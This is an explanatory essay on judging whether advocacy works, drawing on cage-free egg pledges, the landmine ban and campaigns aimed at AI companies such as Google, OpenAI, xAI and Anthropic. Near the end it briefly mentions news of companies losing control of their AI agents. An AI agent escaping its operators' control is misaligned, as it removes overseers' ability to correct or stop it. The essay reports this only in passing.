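Tracing the steps from a campaign to a law requires the group to say how its work was supposed to influence the law. If the group credits a draft it sent to the bill's sponsor, for instance, the explanation fails if the sponsor's staff never opened it. But almost any active group can assemble a plausible account, especially when it chooses the witnesses.

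Reliable witnesses to a campaign's influence are scarce. Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017), in *Refining advocacy assessment*, point out that much advocacy happens in private conversations, sometimes between only two people. Either person may exaggerate or play down the group's influence, so an evaluator does not know in which direction the testimony is biased. For example, a lobbyist may want to impress a funder, while a legislator may want to appear independent. The same few people often work on an issue for years, moving between government, charities and funders, which leaves few outsiders who could confirm what happened.

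### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing is a stricter way to investigate a single case. The investigator lists the rival explanations, works out what evidence to expect if each were true, and then looks for that evidence. In *Evaluating advocacy*, Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017) suggest combining process tracing with Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability as evidence comes in. They reviewed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy, all of attempts to change the behaviour of individuals or groups, and found no comparable evaluation of a campaign to change policy.

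The usefulness of a piece of evidence depends on its certainty, meaning how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and its uniqueness, meaning how unlikely it would be if the explanation were false. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named the tests that rely on these two properties.

A hoop test looks for evidence with high certainty. If a group persuaded a sponsor over several months, they should have left some trace of contact. Finding no trace would seriously weaken the explanation, but finding one would support it only a little, since sponsors meet many groups that do not persuade them. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence with high uniqueness, such as a private email in which the sponsor says she would have dropped the bill without the group's help. Such an email would nearly settle the question, but its absence would prove little because few people write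 them.

As an invented example, suppose a state passes an AI law and a group claims to have been decisive, meaning that the law would not have passed without it. Before looking at the evidence, an evaluator gives the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true. This is fairly generous. Baumgartner and colleagues counted 2,221 major advocates on 214 sides, or about ten a side, so even if exactly one of the ten had been decisive, a group picked at random would have only a 10 per cent chance of being the one.

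The evaluator then discovers that the law copies the group's draft. The evaluator had put the chance of this at 60 per cent if the group was decisive and 15 per cent if it was not. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.50

Out of 1,000 such groups, 200 would be decisive and 800 would not. In each set, 120 groups would have their draft copied, so a group whose draft was copied is as likely to have been decisive as not.

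Next, the evaluator searches the sponsor's diary and the group's files but finds no record of any meeting between them. The chance of this is 5 per cent if the group was decisive and 50 per cent if it was not:

(0.50 × 0.05) ÷ (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.50 × 0.50) ≈ 0.09

Of the 120 decisive groups with copied drafts, only 6 would have no recorded meeting, compared with 60 of the other 120. The evaluator found no record, so the group's claim failed a hoop test and its probability fell from 50 to 9 per cent. A record would have raised it only to 66 per cent.

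Smoking-gun evidence has the opposite pattern, because finding it changes the probability much more than not finding it. Suppose the sponsor's private email had a 20 per cent chance of turning up if the group was decisive, and a 1 per cent chance if it was not. If the probability that the group was decisive again starts at 50 per cent, finding the email would raise it to 95 per cent, while not finding the email would lower it only to 45 per cent.

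The answers depend heavily on the guessed probabilities. Legislators often borrow drafts from allies whose views they already share, so perhaps the chance of copying from a group that was not decisive should be 40 per cent instead of 15. The copied draft would then raise the probability that the group was decisive from 20 per cent to only 27. The second calculation also assumes that the missing meeting is equally informative whether or not the sponsor copied the draft. If the group worked entirely by phone and email, the lack of a meeting would hardly matter. An evaluator can at least write the probabilities down before searching for evidence, so that critics can dispute a particular number and nobody can adjust it afterwards to suit the result.

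Even a group with only a 9 per cent chance of having been decisive may have contributed. It could have improved the wording of a law that would have passed anyway. Or it and another group could each have had enough influence to get the law passed alone, in which case neither was decisive.

### Experiments on legislators

Researchers can estimate a counterfactual more directly if the legislators a campaign contacts are chosen at random. The legislators it doesn't contact show roughly what the others would have done without the contact. Each such study answers a narrow question, and the results conflict, although the foreword to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), from the education advocacy group 50CAN, promises "clear answers on which advocacy tactics get proven results".

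Two experiments by the political scientist Daniel Bergan are the most encouraging for campaigners. In the first, from 2009, volunteers emailed a random selection of New Hampshire legislators in favour of a bill. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, each of these legislators received about three emails, and support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them than among the others. Three emails may have more influence in New Hampshire than elsewhere, since each legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

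The second experiment, with Rick Cole, used phone calls from constituents to legislators in Michigan, whose legislature has 148 seats. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that the calls made legislators 11 to 12 per cent more likely to support the bill, whatever their party or gender and however competitive their district. Each legislator contacted received 22, 33 or 65 calls. Those who received 65 were, if anything, less responsive, although the sample was too small to be sure. Each experiment covered only one bill, so neither shows how much the effect varies from issue to issue.

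Legislators may respond to a campaign because they learn from it what voters want. In 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans. They gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts, and those legislators voted more in line with local opinion. Showing legislators what voters think helps a campaign only if the voters agree with it.

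Professional lobbying did worse. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, which covered 81 members of a 99-seat chamber, a disabled veteran who advocated for other veterans briefed legislators in person on some of 16 bills. Legislators cosponsored 13.5 per cent of the bills on which he was assigned to brief them, compared with 16.3 per cent in the control group. In the other three, each with between 196 and 210 legislators, lobbyists for colleges asked legislators to tweet in support of education funding and gave some of them, chosen at random, information about a particular programme. Hardly anyone tweeted, and the information made no detectable difference.

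The researchers also had a member of the legislature's own staff give the veterans' briefings, and concluded that this messenger was influential. Legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills in the staffer's group, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the group contained, by chance, more than its share of two popular bills. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the gain was 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which is compatible with no effect. The lobbyists also began after others had drafted the bills, and they may have more influence over what goes into a draft.

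The same researchers describe other experiments suggesting that the messenger and the setting matter. Alan Yan found in 2020 that a call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though he found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Christian Grose and colleagues found in 2022 that lobbying a legislator's staffer raised the legislator's public support for the policy by 12 percentage points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner.

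Shifting some votes usually isn't enough to change a law, because most votes are not close. *Writing Your Representatives* includes a rough model that combines the two Bergan experiments with voting records. Its median estimate is that changing one outcome takes 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress, with a 90 per cent range for Congress of 810,000 to 17 million. The author, who is interested in campaigns for AI safety laws, valued the time needed to change one outcome in Congress at $58 million. The model extends results from two state bills to a national legislature, so it is mainly useful for showing how little a single message is likely to achieve.

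### Can campaigners learn quickly from clear results?

Ruthenis wanted clear conditions mainly so that organisers could quickly adjust and try again. Clear conditions do let organisers see quickly that a campaign has lost, but finding out whether its method was worse than another takes far longer.

Suppose one method wins 10 per cent of campaigns and another wins 20 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power) and no more than a 5 per cent chance of announcing one that does not exist (5 per cent significance). A standard approximation gives the number of campaigns needed for each method:

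(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

The first bracket depends on the chosen significance level and power. The second is larger when results vary more between campaigns, and dividing by the square of the difference means that small differences take many more campaigns to detect. Organisers would need about 200 campaigns per method, or 400 in total. At three months each, one group running them in sequence would take a century.

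A trial with many groups campaigning at once would be faster, but the groups would soon run out of frontier developers to approach. Their campaigns would also influence one another, and opponents would adapt before the trial ended. Buffardi and colleagues found that organisations tend to use all their tactics at once, so nobody can separate the effects. Switching tactics is also hard, because a group that is good at publicity cannot suddenly start suing people.

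Many decisions need less certainty than this, and very large differences take fewer campaigns to detect. About 20 campaigns per method should be enough to tell a 10 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one. When the difference is smaller, even a long losing streak leaves a lot of doubt. If organisers think their method is equally likely to have a 10 per cent or a 20 per cent success rate, ten straight defeats should make them only 76 per cent confident that the rate is 10 per cent.

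Organisers can learn more from a defeat if they find out which step of the campaign failed. For example, the chief executive may never have seen the letter, or may have read it and objected to the cost. From either finding, the group would know what to change next time, without needing data from 200 campaigns. To find this out, organisers need evidence about each step, which a victory condition alone does not provide.

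Groups can also test smaller outcomes, such as whether an office replies or agrees to a meeting. Each message then counts as a separate trial. A group could send each of two versions of a letter to 200 congressional offices and compare the replies within weeks. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Whether the request mentioned the donations was decided at random. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to take part when the donations were mentioned. The researchers note in their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network that these were ordinary donors without famous names or huge gifts.

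But they measured access, and a meeting may not change what a legislator does. In the veterans' experiment, the advocate met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators, yet cosponsorship did not rise. Some legislators answered the college lobbyists' emails with form letters that praised education but took no position on the funding. A group that chose its letters by counting replies could easily come to favour vague requests that every office is happy to answer. Cosponsorships and recorded votes take longer to collect but are closer to what a campaign wants from a legislature.

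## What do campaigns of this kind in other fields show?

Animal welfare groups have had far more targets than AI campaigners, who can approach only a handful of frontier developers. The Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of 84 such groups in 72 countries, counts more than 3,000 company commitments, many of them pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The campaign to ban anti-personnel mines could approach every government in the world, nearly 200 in all. Both campaigns made specific demands with public results, and both began long enough ago that we can see which wins lasted.

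### How a cage-free campaign runs

Only about 16 per cent of the world's laying hens live outside cages. *Tactics In Practice*, a review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, explains why campaigners approach companies that buy eggs more often than they approach farmers. Farmers rarely give up cages unless their customers require it, and one large customer can influence many farms. Campaigners therefore demand that a supermarket, restaurant chain, hotel group or food manufacturer use only cage-free eggs by a stated year.

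Campaigners start with a private request. They may point out that competitors have already pledged, and offer to help find suppliers. If the company refuses, they go public. According to The Humane League, an American charity that runs many of these campaigns, protests and shaming in the media usually lead to a pledge. Campaigners can also pressure a stubborn company's business partners, a tactic that some experienced organisers consider one of their most dependable.

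The groups check whether a company has kept its pledge by reading its public reports, asking its suppliers or relying on outside audits. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance published a list of "Rotten Eggs", nine restaurant companies, including Shake Shack and Krispy Kreme, that had not announced meeting their 2025 deadlines. Groups also negotiate new deadlines. The supermarket company Ahold Delhaize put off its 2025 deadline, then agreed to a 2032 deadline after a further campaign.

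Each campaign has two success conditions, the pledge and its fulfilment, which can be years apart. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores took an average of about six and a half years to fulfil their pledges.

### How many companies kept their pledges?

Sarfas reported in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92 per cent of cage-free egg pledges with deadlines of 2024 or earlier. But more than 1,000 pledges, about 40 per cent of the total, fell due in 2025. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled only 64 per cent of all pledges due by the end of 2025. Because that figure includes the older pledges, the rate for those due in 2025 must be lower. The companies that chose early deadlines probably found the change easiest.

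These rates are based on the number of pledges, not the number of hens, so a single hotel's pledge can count as much as a supermarket chain's. They also vary by region, at 70 per cent in Europe, 58 per cent in Asia and 50 per cent in Latin America.

Some companies quietly dropped their cage-free promises. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) lists Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods as having removed their policies and missed the deadline, and Hershey, Danone and Campbell's as having reached 100 per cent. The supermarket chain Kroger also missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

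Other companies narrowed or postponed their pledges. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, covers ten international companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025. Unilever reports 100 per cent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania is 7 per cent, and it has said it will end its global commitment. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. Elsewhere it will "continue to monitor the availability and affordability of cage-free eggs", which has no clear failure condition. Sodexo has extended its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries.

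A company's head office may also pledge changes at sites it doesn't fully control. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* finds that in several markets, franchised hotels report cage-free rates about 20 to 50 percentage points lower than hotels the brand manages itself.

The same groups have done much worse with a more complicated demand. Under the Better Chicken Commitment of 2016, companies promise to use slower-growing breeds of meat chicken, give the birds more space and better housing, slaughter them less painfully, and have outsiders verify all this. By February 2026, companies were known to have fulfilled 6 per cent of the pledges due by 2025. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since 76 per cent of companies with those deadlines had published nothing about their progress.

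Cost is part of the explanation, because farmers particularly resist the slower-growing breeds, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap by itself. Faunalytics estimates that meeting this standard adds 6 to 22 per cent to the cost of producing chicken, similar to the increase of at least 8 to 19 per cent for cage-free eggs. The chicken campaign is also younger and asks for five changes instead of one.

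### How much did the campaigns achieve?

The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 6 per cent in 2015 to 46 per cent in recent data. Campaigners cannot take credit for the whole increase, because ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. The European Union banned the most basic cages from 2012.

*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, a statistical study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is the best attempt to separate the effect of cage-free pledges from other causes. It covers 44 countries over 13 years and controls for new laws, bird flu and lasting differences between countries. The researchers also tested for reverse causation, since a country with many cage-free farms might attract more pledges. On average, one more pledge in a country raised the cage-free share there by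 0.035 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. At that rate, 100 pledges would move 3.5 per cent of a country's hens out of cages. Pledges were not assigned at random, so the researchers may have missed some other cause, but few advocacy campaigns have evidence this good that they contributed to a change.

For the value of the money spent, the usual source is an estimate that Saulius Šimčikas published in 2019, Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar*. It covers the egg and chicken-meat pledges that all charities won between 2005 and 2018. The main inputs for eggs are subjective ranges, each of which Šimčikas thought 90 per cent likely to contain the true value:

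| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Hens under pledges that would otherwise be in cages | 240 to 390 million a year |
| Share of those hens whose conditions change as promised | 48 to 84 per cent |
| Years for which the pledges make a difference | 4 to 36 |
| Spending on cage-free campaigns | $36 to $84 million |

A simplified calculation with values from inside these ranges shows how they combine:

(300 million hens × 0.66 × 15 years) ÷ $60 million ≈ 50 hen-years per dollar

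The result depends mostly on how many years the pledges make a difference. It falls to 13 hen-years per dollar if they do so for only 4 years and rises to 119 if they do so for 36. The number of years depends on how soon a law or a change in shoppers' tastes would have produced the same change without the campaigns. Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy, had earlier assumed five years, which he considered very conservative. That would give about 17 hen-years per dollar.

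Šimčikas tried to exclude companies that would have changed anyway, such as the German retailers that made four of the six largest worldwide pledges, since more than 90 per cent of Germany's hens were already outside cages. Overall, Šimčikas estimated that 79 to 180 million of the hens under pledges would have been cage-free without the campaigns.

The largest omission is the cost of making companies keep their pledges. The charity Compassion in World Farming estimated that winning a pledge makes up only half of a group's costs, and follow-up the other half. On that basis, the benefit per dollar would be about half as large. Companies have kept 64 per cent of their pledges, which is near the middle of Šimčikas's range. This supports the forecast less than it seems to, because the forecast was for hens rather than pledges, and it assumed that campaigners would spend little on enforcement,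 when in fact they kept pressing companies to comply.

Šimčikas later made a more detailed estimate, still unpublished, that included campaigns for laws. It put the figure at 65 years of chicken life per dollar for 2019 and 2020, and about 2.5 times that for 2016 to 2018. This suggests that the early campaigns were even more cost-effective than the first estimate implied and that cost-effectiveness then fell, as one would expect if the most willing companies pledged first.

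A hen-year "affected" is a year that a hen spends in a barn or aviary instead of a cage, which is only a partial improvement. Open Philanthropy's *Cage-Free Reforms* cites an estimate by the Welfare Footprint Project that the move cuts the time hens spend in disabling pain by 64 per cent and in the milder "hurtful" pain by 57 per cent. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare?* is more cautious, noting that every existing housing system has its own drawbacks. Anyone who doubts the pain estimates can accept all the figures on pledges and still think the campaigns achieved much less for hens.

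### The ban on anti-personnel mines

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-profits, wanted a complete ban on the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of landmines, a demand it repeats in the preface to its *Landmine Monitor 2025*. Governments adopted a treaty along these lines in 1997, and it came into force on 1 March 1999. Members must also destroy their stockpiles, clear mined land and help victims.

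A complete ban is easier to check than a rule about responsible use, because a member of the Mine Ban Treaty breaks it if its soldiers lay even one anti-personnel mine. Membership is also easy to check. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 166 members and 31 countries that have not joined.

The effect on casualties is harder to judge. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* reports that yearly casualties fell from 7,093 in 2020 to about 4,700 in 2022 before rising again. But half of the 2025 casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), which don't belong to the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the Syrian increase to people returning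 home after the fall of the Assad government. Afghanistan is a member but still had almost 500 casualties. Old mines keep killing people after a government joins the treaty, so a high total doesn't show that members are violating it.

The conduct of member governments is a better test. Ukraine is the only member among the governments that Human Rights Watch names as using the mines in the latest period, although there are unconfirmed reports of use on the border between Thailand and Cambodia. This suggests that most members obey the treaty. It doesn't show how many would have laid mines without it, since the countries that expected to need mines had the most reason to stay out, and Russia, India and South Korea never joined.

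In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, all citing the threat from Russia. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country files it (Human Rights Watch, 2025), and by November 2026 all five had left. Lebanon had joined in the meantime, so the treaty had 162 members. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia. The treaty does not allow suspension, and Ukraine has since produced new mines, including some that drones can drop.

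The withdrawals will also lead to new stockpiles of the kind the treaty requires members to destroy. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the campaign, doubts that mines are much use in drone warfare and thinks these governments want to show voters that they are doing something. Even if she is right, the decision to withdraw was up to the governments. The ban held in most countries for more than 25 years, which is a good result for any campaign, but it failed where members felt most endangered.

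### Would these methods work on AI developers?

When a restaurant chain refused to go cage-free, campaigners could try another, and they could point to each pledge when approaching the next company. AI campaigners have little room for such practice because there are only a few frontier developers, though they could find more targets among cloud companies and business customers. The industry's concentration also helps them, because a single win against a frontier developer would cover a large part of frontier AI. In India, by contrast, many eggs reach shoppers through street vendors, so advocates cannot change the market by winning over one dominant company.

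An important difference between campaigns is how much good partial success does. When one supermarket stops selling caged eggs, the hens that supply it benefit even if every rival refuses, so if the companies are of similar size, keeping 64 per cent of pledges does roughly 64 per cent of the good. Some AI demands work the same way. A developer that protects its models better against theft reduces one source of danger whatever its rivals do. A pause is different, because if two out of three developers stop, the third may take the lead.

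Compliance was also fairly cheap. In the United States, cage-free eggs cost shoppers only about 21 to 23 cents more a dozen, and some shoppers are willing to pay extra. The cost of producing eggs rose by a proportion comparable to the 10 per cent of extra computing power that Ruthenis thought might put developers off. But eggs are a small part of what most food companies buy, while computing power is one of a developer's main expenses. Publishing test results would cost a developer little, but a developer that paused for a long time could lose its position in the industry, so its leaders might come to see a promise to pause much as Poland came to see the mine ban.

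Campaigners in other fields could count hens in cages and people injured by explosives, although the counts did not show why they changed. AI campaigners cannot count catastrophes that have not happened yet, so they have to count something else, such as published reports or outside inspections, and hope that these are related to the danger. Companies can also exploit the wording of a pledge, as the food companies did when they limited worldwide pledges to their biggest markets. An AI developer could similarly apply a promise about "our models" only to those it sells to the public and not to those it uses internally.

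Time may be the hardest condition to meet. A restaurant chain's six and a half years would be far too long for anyone who expects dangerous AI before then, so AI campaigners need demands that a company can carry out within months. They would also need money for the period after the pledge, which would account for half the campaign's cost if Compassion in World Farming's estimate carries over to AI.

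## What have campaigns aimed at AI companies achieved?

The best-measured campaign against AI companies concerned software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. All three products had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results in February 2018 as *Gender Shades*, which named the companies.

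### Naming companies in a public audit

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 to find out whether the publicity had changed the products. They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named. The test used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by sex and skin colour. It measured each product's error rate separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's highest and lowest error rates across these four groups.

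| Company | Named in 2018? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 | 8.7% |

The auditors had sent the paper to the companies, with the names removed, in December 2017, about seven weeks before the New York Times covered it. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two companies took about 190 days. Each company also knew that the audit named its competitors, and none wanted to be the last to improve.

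The comparison with Amazon and Kairos has two weaknesses. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so those products may have been improving too. The researchers also did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was selling face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*. The announcements IBM and Microsoft made about their updates are better evidence, because both referred to the study.

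Amazon's later results also support the idea that naming companies works. *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon in January 2019. That October, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested its software on photographs of celebrities for *Saving Face* (2020) and found a gap of only 0.5 points in guessing gender. Clarifai, which no auditor had named before, had a gap of 19.1 points on the same photographs. The celebrity photographs may have been easier than the parliamentary ones, but that would not explain why Clarifai did so much worse than Amazon.

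The improvement was narrow. When Raji and colleagues tested the same products on estimating age, Microsoft's and Amazon's both had gaps of about 29 points. The researchers suggested that companies may fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test. IBM also did some harm in trying to fix the problem, because it built a more varied set of faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them.

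Some campaigners wanted companies to stop selling face recognition to the police, however accurate it was. They won much of this in June 2020, during the protests for racial equality in the United States. IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely, and Microsoft promised not to sell to American police until a federal law regulated the technology. Civil rights groups had cited the audits in their letters to companies for two years, but the companies probably acted when they did because of the protests.

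### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demanding that Google cancel the contract and adopt a policy that it would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

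The employees very probably made a difference, because Google had wanted the contract and had no other obvious reason to give it up. But they didn't get everything they had asked for, since Google let the contract run until it expired and its principles allowed other kinds of military work. The Pentagon also continued Project Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the campaign changed Google's conduct much more than it changed the use of AI in war.

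Google removed the pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months, citing global competition in AI. In April 2026, it announced an agreement for classified military work. Under the agreement, the government may use Google's models for any lawful purpose, according to Dennis (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*. The agreement excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only if they lack "appropriate human oversight and control".

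Staff protested again, with less success. HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes how Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on electricity grids, helped to organise a union drive at Google DeepMind and a demonstration outside its London office. She resigned in October 2026 and later said petitions had not been enough and staff should have gone on strike. Another researcher, Andreas Kirsch, resigned because he thought Google's oversight of military uses was inadequate. Google says it reviews public contracts under its AI principles and staff can raise concerns without retaliation.

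By 2026 Google had more reason to refuse its employees' demands. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also had clearance to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so Google could expect to lose business to them if it withdrew. Google had also shown in 2024 that it would fire protesters, after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

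The demand was that OpenAI release former employees from these terms and let them keep their equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI wide power over former employees' shares. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or cancel their equity.

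The reporting almost certainly caused OpenAI to withdraw the terms, since they had been in place for years and were gone within days of it. Two senior safety leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned that same week, which made the story harder for the company to ignore. The win also helped later campaigns, because former employees could criticise OpenAI without risking their savings.

Some advocates also targeted OpenAI's recruitment. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, a 2024 forum post, asked a careers charity to stop advertising the company's vacancies, partly because of the exit agreements. The charity had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work after the news stories a month earlier, so the post did not cause that cut, and the charity kept the remaining listings.

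Current employees still have reason to be careful. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The researchers warned that others may now hesitate to raise concerns or work with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). OpenAI said there had been a breach of trust but did not explain it in detail.

### Safety reports and policies

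At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would evaluate their models for severe risks and publish safety frameworks. Advocates could then demand that the companies keep these promises.

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its first safety document for the model until about three weeks later. The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's office in June. In August, it organised a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked for a timetable for future safety reports and the names of the outside bodies that tested each model. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

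When Google launched its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on dangerous capabilities. That was close to what the parliamentarians wanted for a single release, but not the standing timetable they had requested. The letter may have helped, but so may the European Union's code of practice, which Google had signed that summer, and a law California had just passed requiring such reports from January.

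The Midas Project is a non-profit that specialises in making this kind of demand. Its first major campaign asked Cognition, a start-up that makes AI coding agents, to publish a safety policy based on testing. It is unclear whether Cognition changed anything in response. The group also tracked the Seoul promises and reported in February 2025 that companies had fallen short of them (The Midas Project, 2025).

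One of those companies was Elon Musk's xAI, which published a draft framework that month and promised a final version within three months. In May, The Midas Project drew attention to the missed deadline, and xAI published the framework in August. By then, researchers at rival companies had also publicly criticised xAI, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the European code. The Midas Project can fairly claim to have contributed, but much of the pressure to publish came from a deadline that xAI had set for itself.

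### Control of OpenAI

The most ambitious of these campaigns tried to stop OpenAI from removing its non-profit parent's control over the business. The company announced the plan in December 2024 to satisfy investors who wanted a more conventional structure. A coalition of Californian charities took its objections to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could go to court to protect charitable assets. So did a separate group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

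In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It still turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general allowed this in October on several conditions:

- The non-profit appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.
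- The directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can require the company to take precautions, and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes to its governance.

The coalition won formal control for the non-profit but did not preserve the old structure. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares, and nearly all of its directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. The campaigners had good reason to believe they had helped, since OpenAI named civic leaders as an influence, but they were not the only pressure on the company. The attorneys general were already investigating, and Musk was suing OpenAI over its move away from its charitable purpose, in a case that went to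 trial (Center for AI Safety, 2026). OpenAI also subpoenaed several of its critics, including The Midas Project's founder, and small organisations had to spend time and money responding.

### Anthropic's draft bill

A more recent campaign concerned a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. According to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the company had been privately showing the draft to others in 2026. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a model, and only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft also included a clause removing states' power to halt dangerous models, but a drafting gap left it without effect.

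After the text leaked, critics attacked it online and asked Anthropic's employees to object. The company's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part about state powers so that states could set standards for outside evaluators and regulate emergency shutdown mechanisms.

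But it did not offer to let states halt training or deployment, which Wiblin considers the most important power in AI regulation. So the critics won changes to the bill within weeks but lost, for now, on the main point. Wiblin says that public pressure on AI companies has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort put into it, partly because companies fear that talented staff will leave or refuse to join. He may overstate its success, because he is trying to recruit people to this work and because successes are easier to remember than campaigns that nobody noticed.

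### Researchers who quit

The employees who signed the letters discussed earlier kept their jobs. In 2022, lc made a more demanding appeal, asking researchers to stop building advanced AI altogether. Several researchers have resigned publicly, though most gave their own reasons and did not credit any campaign.

William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported several departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February 2026. Those leaving included Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, who warned that "the world is in peril" from AI and other dangers. Alex Turner, who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, left in June.

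On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported that the announcement had passed 170 million views within about a week. Three television networks interviewed him, and politicians began to talk about AI risk in public.

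His message was similar to those of Saunders and Sharma, so its wording cannot explain the difference in attention. Understanding AI points to a summer of news about companies losing control of their AI agents, and to existing public anger over data centres. It may also have mattered that important people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, which Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identifies as the new element. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

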